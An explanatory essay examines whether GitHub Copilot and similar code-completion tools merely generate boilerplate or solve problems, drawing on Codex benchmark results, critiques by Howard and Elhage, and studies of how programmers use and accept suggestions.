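# Are GitHub Copilot and similar tools boilerplate generators or general problem solvers?

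## What the question asks and how code completion works

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, released a preview in June 2021 and opened Copilot to everyone a year later. At first it only suggested the next line or few lines as a programmer typed. It has since gained a chat window and agents, which edit files, run the tests and try again. Other companies sell similar tools.

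Some programmers see GitHub Copilot and similar tools as generators of boilerplate, the routine code they have written many times before. Others think the tools solve problems, meaning that someone can describe what a program should do and the tool will work out how. Both descriptions are vague enough that people can argue about them without disagreeing on any fact, so the terms need careful definition.

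### Boilerplate, specification and correctness

*Boilerplate* has no single agreed meaning. *API Design Implications of Boilerplate Client Code* (2019) uses the word for code that programmers have to put in many places with little or no change. *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* (2024), an interview study, adds that such code contributes nothing to the business purpose of a program, though the program will not start without it. A workable definition that covers both is routine code whose form convention largely fixes. Here is a short test in the language Java:

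```java
package shop;

import static org.junit.Assert.assertEquals;
import org.junit.Test;

public class PriceTest {
    @Test
    public void addsTax() {
        assertEquals(120, Price.withTax(100));
    }
}
```

Only the `assertEquals` line required a decision, that tax should bring a price of 100 to 120. A programmer could copy the rest from almost any Java test and change the names. Long before language models, editors could generate this kind of skeleton from file templates with blanks for the names, and *Customizing Host IDE for Non-programming Users of Pure Embedded DSLs* (2020) recommends such templates for Java tests. "Boilerplate generator" is therefore a modest description, since it puts Copilot in the same class as the templates, only more flexible.

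A task is *well specified* when its description settles what counts as a correct result. For example, in a beginner's exercise from the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the reader completes a function that adds up a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty. The exercise includes three checks: the list 1, 2, 3 should give 6, the empty list should give 0, and the list −2, 5 should give 3. "Make the checkout page less confusing" is not well specified, because two competent programmers could produce quite different pages and no test would settle which was right.

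Code that returns the right results has *functional correctness*. Programmers usually judge it by unit tests, small programs that compare one piece of code with an expected result, as the three checks do. *Non-functional requirements* are demands on how the code works, such as security, speed or ease of change. This Python function is functionally correct and may still be unacceptable:

```python
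def has_duplicates(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

The code correctly detects whether a list contains duplicates, but it compares every item with every later one, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million different items. A version that recorded the items already seen would need about a million look-ups. Both versions would pass an ordinary unit test on a list of five items.

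### From the cursor to the grey text

Copilot began as inline completion, which suggests code at the cursor while the programmer types. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) describe a typical case, modelled on sessions they watched. A programmer has to read rules of the form `AB => C` from a file. He writes a comment explaining the format, starts a function, and pauses at the line that should split each rule in two. Grey text appears with the correct call to split the rule at the arrow. He glances at it and presses Tab to accept. If he had disliked it, he could have kept typing.

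During the pause, Copilot first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. John Berryman, a researcher at GitHub (2023), described the model as "just a document completion model" and prompting as writing a pseudo-document whose natural continuation is the code the programmer wants. The first version drew only on the file in front of the programmer. Later versions added matching snippets from other open tabs and used the code after the cursor as well as before it, which GitHub calls "fill-in-the-middle". According to GitHub (2023), the snippets from open tabs raised acceptance by 5% in relative terms and the code after the cursor by 10%. The prompt was limited to about 6,000 characters at that time, a few pages of code, because larger models were too slow to keep up with typing.

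Small additions to the prompt improved Copilot's suggestions a good deal. Early versions sometimes suggested Python at the top of a file in a C# project because nothing above the cursor indicated the language. GitHub's engineers put the file's path at the top of the prompt. A name like `connectiondatabase.py` indicates both the language and the probable subject, and Johan Rosenkilde, one of the engineers, recalled that this allowed Copilot to suggest boilerplate at the top of a file.

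The model then produces the continuation one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The editor doesn't always show the result. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, only 31% of generated completions appeared on screen. Programmers accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all the completions generated.

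Nothing in this process runs the code. In 2023 GitHub stated on its product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, that Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests", so the code may not work or even make sense. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions lists filters for harmful content, insecure code and matches with public code, and JetBrains drops some suggestions that would not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn them into a program. None of these filters checks whether the code does what the programmer wanted, so a line that adds 25% tax where the shop charges 20% would pass them all.

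*The road to better completions* (2025) describes how GitHub tests a new completion model before release. The model fills gaps in real projects, which must then build and pass their unit tests. One failure the article shows is a suggestion that would have left `dataet` in place of `dataset`. When a suggestion appears in somebody's editor, the only check on its correctness is the person reading it.

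### Completion, product and model

All this concerns inline completion, and "Copilot" can also mean the whole product or the model underneath. People slide from one to another constantly. The product contains several models at once: a user who switches the model behind the grey text, GitHub explains, leaves the models behind chat and next edit suggestions as they were. (Next edit suggestions, which GitHub launched in February 2025, predict where the programmer will make the next change as well as what it will be.)

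The best general model is not the best at completion. GitHub found that newer chat models, which write good code from a description in English, did worse at filling a gap in the middle of a file. They put code in the wrong place, repeated the code before the cursor or overwrote the code after it. GitHub trained its own model for completion. Weak completions are therefore poor evidence of what the strongest models can do, and a strong model's benchmark score is little guide to how good the completions will be.

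GitHub tuned the original Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, the share of shown completions that programmers accept. It later concluded that focusing heavily on this number could favour many short, simple suggestions. Some of the boilerplate in early completions may therefore have come from that target rather than from the model's limits. GitHub still recommends inline suggestions, one of Copilot's features, particularly for boilerplate, repetitive patterns and common idioms. It warns that they may miss larger design problems because they work only from the code around them.

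### Why code is easy to predict

Even before Copilot existed, there was good reason to expect a text predictor to do well on routine code. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle and colleagues (2012) conjectured that although programming languages allow endless variety, the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. For example, a programmer who has typed `for (i=0;i<10` will nearly always continue with `;i++) {`.

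To measure this they used an n-gram model, about the simplest language model there is. It predicts each token from the few tokens before it by counting how often, in a body of existing code, that token followed those others. They scored the model by its cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a program $s$ of $n$ tokens $a_1 \dots a_n$ and a model $M$,

$$H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

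where $p_M$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A score of $b$ bits means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among $2^b$ equally likely tokens. English came out at just under 8 bits even with the longest contexts, which is a choice among roughly 250 options. For Java code the figure was between 3 and 4 bits, or 8 to 16 options, and in some projects it fell below 2.

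Java's small, rigid grammar explains only part of its regularity. Hindle and colleagues trained the model on one project and tested how well it predicted code from that project and nine others. If grammar explained everything, it would have done equally well on all of them, but it always did worse on the others. Much of the regularity therefore came from each project's habits, such as its names and its usual ways of writing loops or calling its own functions. This fits GitHub's experience with open tabs a decade later.

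They also built a small completion tool that predicted each token by counting which tokens had followed the previous two. They added its guesses to those of Eclipse, a widely used editor whose completions were based on the rules of Java. On 200 held-out files from five projects, with six suggestions offered each time, the combination made 33–67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone for tokens of up to six characters, and 3–16% more for longer ones.

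How predictable code is depends partly on the programming language. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured how uncertain 18 recent language models were about 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects. Java was easy to predict and shell scripts, the short programs that administrators use to run other programs, were hard, largely regardless of the model. Buggy code is also a little less predictable than correct code. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* covers about 7,000 bug fixes in ten Java projects, and the code tended to be more predictable to a language model after it was fixed. A model's bias towards common code therefore often favours correct code, though it works against a programmer whose unusual code is right.

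Code from language models is even more regular than human code, at least in structure. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human code with code from three language models in Python, Java and C. When names were replaced with neutral markers, leaving only structure, the human code was the least predictable in all three languages. This finding can fairly be cited for the boilerplate view, but it concerns style, and a sound solution to a new problem can consist of ordinary loops.

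Code completion models work by predicting the next token, but that doesn't settle whether they only generate boilerplate or can solve problems in general. Most of the tokens in a difficult algorithm are brackets, variable names and loop headers, and only a handful express its main idea. A model could predict nearly all of the tokens and still miss that handful. To get those right reliably on unfamiliar problems, it would need to do something equivalent to solving them.

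### Deciding what to say

The contrast between generating boilerplate and solving problems is a modern version of a distinction that the computer scientist Fred Brooks made in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the nature of software, and accidental ones, which come with the current way of producing it. Brooks saw the essence of a program as a construct of interlocking concepts: the data, the relations among them, and the algorithms. The hard part is specifying, designing and testing that construct. He thought that most of the great past gains, such as replacing machine code with high-level languages, had come from easing the accidental work of writing it in a programming language, which left the difficulty of "deciding what to say, not saying it".

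From this, Brooks drew an upper limit on how much removing accidental work could speed up programming. If a share $a$ of all the work is accidental, a tool that eliminates it makes the whole job faster by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. When accidental work is half the total, the gain is at most twofold. A tenfold gain requires the accidental share to be nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted it was anywhere near that. He also expected no great help from artificial intelligence, and thought programs could be generated automatically from a problem statement only in areas like sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and the methods of solution are well known.

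Brooks also held that, except below the level of the single statement, no two parts of a program are alike, because programmers turn any repeated part into a shared subroutine. His claim and the research on predictability can both be largely true, since a model that looks back a few tokens works mostly below that level. But he probably overstated his claim, since Hindle and colleagues mention earlier work by Gabel and Su, who found that surprisingly large fragments of code do recur.

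Boilerplate is almost entirely accidental work, so a tool that wrote only boilerplate would fall under Brooks's limit. A general problem solver would have to do some of the essential work. Neither description fits a tool that solves hard tasks only when someone has specified them well. The person who specifies such a task has already done what Brooks considered the hardest single part of building software, deciding precisely what to build. He also thought that clients generally cannot say what they want until they have tried a version of it.

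### What each description predicts

If Copilot and similar tools are boilerplate generators, their results should get worse as a task requires more consecutive steps. A tool that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot notice its mistakes completes twenty steps correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Results should also get worse when a task departs from common patterns or depends on unwritten requirements, and any time saved should come mainly from routine work. If the tools are general problem solvers, they should handle problems unlike those in their training data, finish whole projects, and find and correct their own errors, so that one wrong step does not ruin the rest.

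Some of these tests separate the two descriptions better than others. Both descriptions imply savings on routine work, so only savings on other work can help distinguish them. Human programmers also fail when requirements are unstated, so the fair comparison is with a person who has the same information. A "new" problem has to be new to the model, because contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or answers in the training data, can make recall look like reasoning. Inline completion cannot pass the test of correcting its own errors, whichever model it uses, because it never runs the code and so gets no feedback when something goes wrong.

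## 2021: Codex, the first Copilot and the origin of the boilerplate description

GitHub itself used the word "boilerplate" to advertise Copilot early on. The preview that GitHub (2021) announced on 29 June 2021 could suggest whole functions as well as lines, and it ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on code. That July, KDnuggets' *GitHub Copilot* (2021) reproduced a list of selling points from Copilot's website, including that it "works great for quickly producing boilerplate and repetitive code patterns". The same list made the more ambitious claim that a programmer could describe some logic in a comment and let Copilot write the code.

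GitHub also published a test result, which Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* (2021) quoted on launch day. GitHub's staff had deleted the bodies of Python functions from open-source projects with good tests and let Copilot fill them in. It got 43% of them right at the first attempt and 57% within ten attempts. Codex was trained on public projects, so some of the deleted code may have been in its training data.

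A later version of GitHub's page accidentally includes an example of wrong code that looks right. To advertise Copilot's help with unit tests, the page shows a short function that removes a file name's extension, with a test underneath. The function cuts the name at its last full stop, which turns `notes.txt.gz` into `notes.txt`. The test checks for `notes`, so it would fail.

### What OpenAI measured

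*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is OpenAI's paper on Codex. The researchers started from GPT, OpenAI's family of general language models, and trained them further on Python code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which store projects' files and their history. They collected the code in May 2020 and removed files that looked machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex, so the paper's results are for a closely related model rather than the product itself.

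The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, a new benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 164 Python problems. Each problem has a function's name and inputs, a docstring (an English description at the top of the function) and an average of about eight unit tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

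A solution counted as correct only if it passed all the tests. Earlier researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from Codex often scored higher on resemblance than correct ones. The choice of scoring matters for interpreting the results that followed, because a pure boilerplate generator could do well on resemblance.

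The problems vary a lot in difficulty. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a single attempt by the largest Codex model had a 0.9 probability of passing. The probability was 0.17 for a problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. It was 0.005 for a third problem, which supplies a function that scrambles text by rotating each group of three characters and asks for the function that unscrambles it.

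The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, the general model that OpenAI had hoped would write code, solved none. The table compares Codex with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and with the largest free model from Tabnine, which sold code completion before Copilot existed.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
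| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 70.2% for the last figure.) The attempts are independent samples. The software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different programs, and a problem counts as solved if any of them passes the tests.

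The name of this measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. Simply drawing *k* samples and looking gives an erratic answer, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number $n$, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated how often a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

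The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only wrong programs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all problems. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them are correct, and $k$ is 2. There are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Treating each attempt as having a 30% chance of success gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The researchers showed that this simpler estimate is too low on average. They used 200 samples per problem.

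Codex was reliable on some problems and almost always failed on others. If it had had the same 28.8% chance on every problem, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them, but they solved 47%. A hundred attempts help most on the problems in between. Even the unscrambling problem, with a 0.005 chance per attempt, has roughly a 40% chance of being solved in a hundred.

HumanEval is some evidence against the boilerplate description even in 2021. Programmers don't have templates for problems like summing the odd numbers in even positions, and Codex was far better at these than the completion tool that preceded it. It also wasn't simply copying. Chen and colleagues cite an early study by a GitHub researcher in which fewer than 0.1% of suggestions matched the training data, and most of those matches were common expressions. But the problems were easy. The researchers compared them to simple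 interview questions, and they expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of them than Codex, despite having read only a tiny fraction as much code.

The high score for 100 attempts also depended on having tests to pick out the right program. A programmer waiting for an inline suggestion has no such tests and wants to see only one suggestion. Chen and colleagues tried choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. They used Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, 44.5% when they picked from 100 samples by probability, and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick.

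The researchers saw the same thing on APPS, a set of harder, competition-style problems. With a single attempt, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview-level ones and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. Each APPS problem comes with three worked examples, so the researchers generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that got all three right. Submitting the first program that passed solved 22.8% of the introductory problems. Choosing programs by running them thus worked far better than choosing the one the model rated most likely, an early sign of why agents that run tests would matter. For 3.7% of the interview-level problems, at least one of the 1,000 unfiltered programs was correct. Without a time limit, the figure would have been 7.9%, since many of the programs were right but too slow.

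### Long descriptions and buggy surroundings

Chen and colleagues also looked for the point at which Codex broke down. They wrote 13 simple operations on a piece of text, each of which takes a line of Python. Examples are converting it to lower case, removing every third character, reversing the order of the words, and adding "apples" after every word. They then chained the operations together into longer and longer docstrings. Here is what a chain of three comes to:

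```python
s = s.lower()
s = "".join(ch for i, ch in enumerate(s) if i % 3 != 0)
s = " ".join(s.split()[::-1])
```

With each added operation, the pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three, so four more operations cut it by a factor of roughly 16 (2⁴) to 81 (3⁴). By contrast, a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten, perhaps with an occasional slip.

This result is the paper's strongest evidence for the boilerplate view. The chains are odd, and few programs in the training data can have added "apples" after every word, but each operation alone is routine. The difficulty must therefore have come from combining them, and combining known steps in a new order is a large part of what people mean by solving a problem. Consistent with this, GitHub said in its FAQ that Copilot worked best when users divided their code into small functions with meaningful names and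 good docstrings, so in practice the programmer did the chaining.

Codex could also lose track of which operation belonged to which variable. In one example the function takes four numbers, `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`. The docstring asks it to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four. Codex wrote this:

```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
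    v = z * w
    return v
```

The function never subtracts 4 from `w`, and it calculates `t` and `u` but never uses them. If `x` is 5, `y` is 1, `z` is 2 and `w` is 6, the right answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 16, but the function returns 12. It would run without an error, and a tired reader could easily accept it.

In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) concluded from results like these that models such as Codex produced code with almost perfect grammar but that their knowledge of what the code meant was "either absent or very limited". One of his examples is a Codex function for testing whether a number is prime, which looks correct but wrongly accepts 1, a mistake human beginners also make. "Very limited" seems fair for 2021, but "absent" is hard to reconcile with Codex's scores on HumanEval, which credits only code that returns the right results.

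Another experiment showed that Codex did not always write the best code it could. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes such as counting one item too few. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

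Chen and colleagues attributed this to the model's training. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow bad code with more bad code, even if it can write better. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused the model, since such bugs are common on GitHub. The result was a problem for Copilot, which built its prompt from the programmer's own file. A programmer with a messy file could expect messier suggestions, and a low rate of correct suggestions in such a file did not necessarily show the limit of the model's ability.

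### How the label caught on

OpenAI's researchers also used the word "boilerplate". In an appendix on misuse, Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex "excels in its ability to write boilerplate", meaning code that takes an experienced engineer little mental effort, but slightly more than copying and pasting. They were considering whether Codex would help criminals write malicious software and judged that it would not help much, so the label was partly a reassurance there.

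Programmers applied the word "boilerplate" to Copilot as soon as it launched. In a long discussion of the launch on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, a tester with the username fzaninotto described two weeks with the tool. It had guessed exactly the code he wanted about one time in ten, and its other suggestions were either rather good or completely off. He was nevertheless "blown away", and found it strongest on tests, documentation and components for React, a library for building web pages. Another commenter wrote that Copilot seemed "to only automate boilerplate and rudimentary patterns", and asked how it would do in a terser programming language. A second suspected that it looked so good because web programming involves so much boilerplate. A third described it, for now, as an automatic source of the snippets he was too lazy to set up himself.

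These three were reacting to testers' reports rather than describing their own use, but the testers' accounts mostly support them. According to a Hackaday summary that August, Simona Winnekes found Copilot helpful for repetitive code and unit tests, but building a whole quiz app with it took her two hours, compared with about 15 minutes by hand. Colin Eberhardt, in Scott Logic's *GitHub Copilot First Thoughts* (2021), was "stunned" by the tool but found checking its work a burden. Hackaday adds that he could accept this for suggestions of two or three lines but would rather have typed larger blocks himself. Rickard (2021), in *One Month of Using GitHub Copilot*, called it amazing and was writing far more lines than before, though he doubted that lines were a good measure of productivity.

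*Taking Flight with Copilot*, by Bird, Ford and colleagues, covers the largest collection of early reports, all 279 posts of general feedback and showcases on the preview's discussion forum. Users praised Copilot for generating simple methods and classes and for matching their naming and formatting. They complained that it sometimes left out defensive checks, such as checking that a list position is not negative. More surprisingly, one user got sensible suggestions in a programming language he had invented, and another passed two coding tests in languages whose complex code was new to him. Several of the researchers worked on Copilot, and people who post on a product's forum are not a random sample, so the posts show the range of experiences better than how common each one was.

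By the time Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub itself was using the boilerplate label to describe what customers did. In VentureBeat's *GitHub Copilot is now public*, Salva, speaking for GitHub, mentioned developers who used it to "quickly generate boilerplate code for common tasks" and others who were learning new languages with it.

### Howard's case against generating boilerplate

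Most people who called Copilot a boilerplate generator thought that generating boilerplate was at least useful, but Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning at fast.ai, questioned that. In *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021), he found the tool "quite magical" to use and then looked closely at the code it had written.

He began with a function, `tar_dir`, to pack a folder into a single archive file and, optionally, compress it in one of three formats. Slightly shortened, Copilot's version was:

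```python
def tar_dir(dir, dest):
    if dest.endswith('.bz2'):
        with tarfile.open(dest, 'w:bz2') as f: ...
    elif dest.endswith('.xz'):
        with tarfile.open(dest, 'w:xz') as f: ...
    elif dest.endswith('.gz'):
        with tarfile.open(dest, 'w:gz') as f: ...
    else: raise ValueError(...)
```

The dots after each `with` stand for the same instruction, which Copilot wrote out three times, so anyone who later changes how the function adds files must change it in three places. Howard asked for compression to be optional, but requesting an uncompressed archive causes an error. His own version reads the format from the file name once and needs a single `with` line. He also pointed out that nobody needed to write the function, since Python's standard library already has one that does the job and handles more formats.

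Copilot wrote a test for `tar_dir` too. To Howard's surprise, the test reused a function he had created earlier in the session, but it failed because it expected the wrong list of file names. He fixed it easily because he could run the test and see the failure, which Copilot could not do.

Howard's next example came from a programmer who had found Copilot invaluable for writing a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text, to extract the comments from Python code. A Python comment starts with `#`, and Copilot suggested `^\s*#.*$`. The `^` stands for the start of a line, so the pattern finds only lines that contain nothing but a comment, whereas the comments in Howard's sample came after code on the same line. That is easy to fix, but `#` can also occur inside quoted text, as in `tag_prefix:str="#"`, and a regular expression cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Howard searched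 the web and within a couple of minutes found an accepted answer that explained this, and a standard Python module that reads comments properly.

In a sense Copilot had done nothing wrong, because the request was for a regular expression and it supplied one, though it also suggested one when Howard took those words out of the request. The programmer needed to be told that the plan would not work. Brooks would have counted this as part of the essential work of deciding what to say, which Copilot did not help with.

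The longest example was a script to fine-tune an image model, which means adapting an already trained model to new pictures. From a one-sentence docstring and very little extra typing, Copilot produced 89 lines that worked. Howard judged that the resulting model would train slowly and be inaccurate. Among other faults, the script did not train the new final part of the network before the rest, and it did not choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) carefully. He estimated that fixing these faults would take many hundreds of lines. With fastai, his group's own library, the task takes four. Howard had an obvious interest in that comparison, but the faults he listed don't depend on it.

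Howard blamed language modelling for the quality of the code. He argued that such models reproduce what people write on average, and that most code on GitHub is fairly old and written by average programmers. Codex's training data also ended at least a year before Copilot appeared. When he asked for fastai code, he got suggestions for version 1, although version 2 had been out for about a year.

From this Howard argued that even entirely correct boilerplate adds work later, because programmers spend most of their time designing, debugging and maintaining code. Older code generators worked from a template, and a programmer who wanted a change could edit the template and generate everything again. Copilot has no such template, so the programmer has to maintain the output itself. Howard said that he almost never wrote boilerplate. Whenever he noticed some, he used Python's flexible features to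 replace the repetitions with a small piece of general code. His interface to GitHub's services came to 40 kilobytes, while an equivalent package in Go had over 100,000 lines, most of them machine-generated.

A commenter on Hacker News similarly argued that the proper cure for boilerplate is better languages and libraries. This argument is good where the programmer controls the design but much weaker elsewhere. For example, a programmer cannot factor out the opening lines of a Java test when the testing library requires them. Howard allowed that Copilot might suit experienced programmers working in an unfamiliar language, and languages like Go, which need a lot of boilerplate and offer few ways to avoid it.

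### Stack Overflow in the editor

Nelson Elhage, an engineer who had long worked on tools for programmers and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had a different doubt, which was that Copilot addressed only a small part of his job. He had not yet been able to try it when he wrote *Some thoughts on GitHub Copilot* (2021) in his newsletter *Musings on computer systems*. He usually found it harder to design the system, work out what to build and find out why something had broken than to write the code inside a function.

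Elhage suggested thinking of Copilot as a way to use Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, without leaving the editor. Like the site, it had broad knowledge of languages, public libraries and common solutions, but almost none of a particular company's code. Copilot could see only the text before the cursor in one file. If a company required its programs to download web pages through an internal function that applied its security settings, Elhage expected Copilot to suggest a standard public library instead, as Stack Overflow would. He granted that Copilot could do more than a search engine, since it could combine pieces of code and adapt them to the surrounding style. He added that an experienced engineer would also struggle without seeing the rest of the project, which makes this weakness more a limit of the early product than of the model.

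He then argued against himself. Stack Overflow is enormously useful to programmers, so a version of it inside the editor might be a big deal even if it never became anything more. The tool would also improve. Cryptographers say that attacks only get better, and they advise people to abandon a cipher at the first sign of weakness. Similarly, he wrote, people should see Copilot as "the worst version of this product GitHub and OpenAI will ever release". Even if Copilot turned out not to matter much in 2021, that would be weak evidence about its successors.

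Copilot moved to OpenAI's newer GPT-4 model in November 2023, according to Wikipedia's *GitHub Copilot*. The HumanEval scores, the sharp drop in performance on chained steps and the suggestions Howard criticized describe the models of 2021 and should not be used to judge the tools of 2026. Better completion models do not make Elhage's remark about function-level code outdated, because it concerns the work of programmers. Only a tool that could also design, investigate and debug would answer it.

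## 2022 to 2024: how programmers used completions and how much time they saved

In 2021 most opinions of Copilot were based on demonstrations and first impressions. Over the next three years, researchers watched programmers use it, GitHub compared its usage logs with a survey, and several companies measured what their staff produced with and without it. All of this work studied people using Copilot, so the results reflect both what the model could do and what the programmers already knew.

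### Acceleration and exploration

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke and colleagues asked 20 people to work on programming tasks with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes and talk through what they were doing. Fifteen came from universities and five from industry, and nine had used Copilot before. Some wrote parts of a chat program, some solved a text puzzle from the contest Advent of Code, and some generated two sequences of numbers and drew graphs of them.

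The researchers concluded that people used Copilot in two ways. In *acceleration mode*, the programmer already knows what to write next and uses Copilot to write it faster. In *exploration mode*, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to look for an approach.

Their example of acceleration is the programmer with the `AB => C` rules, whom they call Axel. Before typing anything, he breaks the puzzle into small jobs, starting with a function that reads the rules. He may see a dozen suggestions while writing that function, and he judges each in a moment by looking for the function names and loops he expects. Copilot saves him keystrokes and the effort of remembering function names, but he does all the planning.

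Participants wanted short suggestions in this mode, usually no more than the rest of the line. One looked at a 16-line suggestion for four seconds and said, "Oh God, no." Three participants with months of access to Copilot had switched it off before the study, partly because the suggestions distracted them. These preferences, like GitHub's early focus on the acceptance rate, would have favoured short, obvious code.

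Emily, the example of exploration, knows Python but is new to data science and has never used matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. She wants a histogram of the first digits of the Fibonacci numbers, so she writes a comment describing it and opens a panel of up to ten suggestions. She reads the first three closely, sees that they have much the same structure, and takes this as a sign that Copilot has understood her. Then she copies the part she likes, runs it and looks at the graph.

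The crucial line in the suggestion she copies is this one:

```python
plt.hist(fib_first_digits, bins=range(0, 10))
```

The code has a small bug that the paper does not mention. In Python, `range(0, 10)` stops at 9, and matplotlib uses these numbers as the edges of the bars, so the last bar runs from 8 to 9 and counts both digits. About 5% of Fibonacci numbers begin with 8 and slightly fewer with 9, so the last bar would be taller than the one for 7. Someone who knew that the bars should keep shrinking would notice, but Emily could easily miss it, even though she did nearly everything a careful user would. Another suggestion in the same panel set the edges correctly.

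Describing Copilot as a boilerplate generator leaves out exploration, which took more time in this study than acceleration did (248.6 minutes in total, against 104.7). But participants explored most when a task involved an unfamiliar library, and Copilot was mostly giving them code that was routine for other programmers. Emily, for example, had trouble with a matplotlib histogram that a data scientist would consider boilerplate. Several participants said they used the panel of suggestions as they would have used Stack Overflow, much as Elhage had predicted.

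Copilot also did worse with code that was new to it. The chat program came with functions that the researchers had written, and at one point Copilot suggested calling `handshake()`, which did not exist. The participant checked and corrected it to `do_dh_handshake()`. Occasionally Copilot did a little more than recall code. One participant saw it add a check that two chat clients were different, which the participant said they probably wouldn't have remembered to do at first.

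Handing over the whole problem went badly. The participant who made the least progress on one task admitted relying on Copilot too much and thought it would have been better to give it smaller pieces. Another accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. This participant never found the cause and spent a long time adding code for an unrelated file operation. The time people spent in exploration mode therefore measures how much they wanted help with planning, and only partly how well Copilot provided it.

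### What an accepted suggestion means

GitHub had far more data on its users than any academic could collect. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched the survey answers of 2,047 users of the free preview with four weeks of their usage logs. These are the averages per user:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Points at which the editor might have asked for a completion | 13,085 |
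| Completions shown | 1,872 |
| Completions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and at least mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

Users accepted 27% of completions. Accepted completions averaged about 50 characters, roughly one line of code. Within ten minutes, users had edited about half of the completions they accepted and had substantially rewritten or removed about a quarter.

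The survey asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with their answers of any usage figure, at 0.24. That is still weak, since squaring it shows that acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The share of accepted completions that were still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with the answers.

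Ziegler and colleagues argued that this made sense because a rough draft worth tinkering with can be more useful than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research*, a plain-language account of the same study, gives the example of a Copilot team member on a flight without internet. This person missed Copilot's suggestions of whole patterns, or of "pre-populated boilerplate" that needed only slight changes, more than its skill at closing brackets. The article also stated that Copilot supplied parts for developers to assemble, and that GitHub had not designed it to build software by itself.

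An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily correct. One participant in the study by Barke and colleagues accepted 15 lines, then deleted most of them and kept only the outline of the branches. Another accepted 40 lines because they were close enough to modify. Both would count as successes in GitHub's logs. A rejected suggestion may also have been correct, since people in acceleration mode turned down long suggestions without reading them properly.

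Ziegler and colleagues warned that acceptance rate could easily mislead. A programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would be no more productive. GitHub could also raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other, which would turn one acceptance into two without helping anyone. Ziegler and colleagues recommended using the rate to compare small changes to a model, but advised against treating it as the sole measure of quality.

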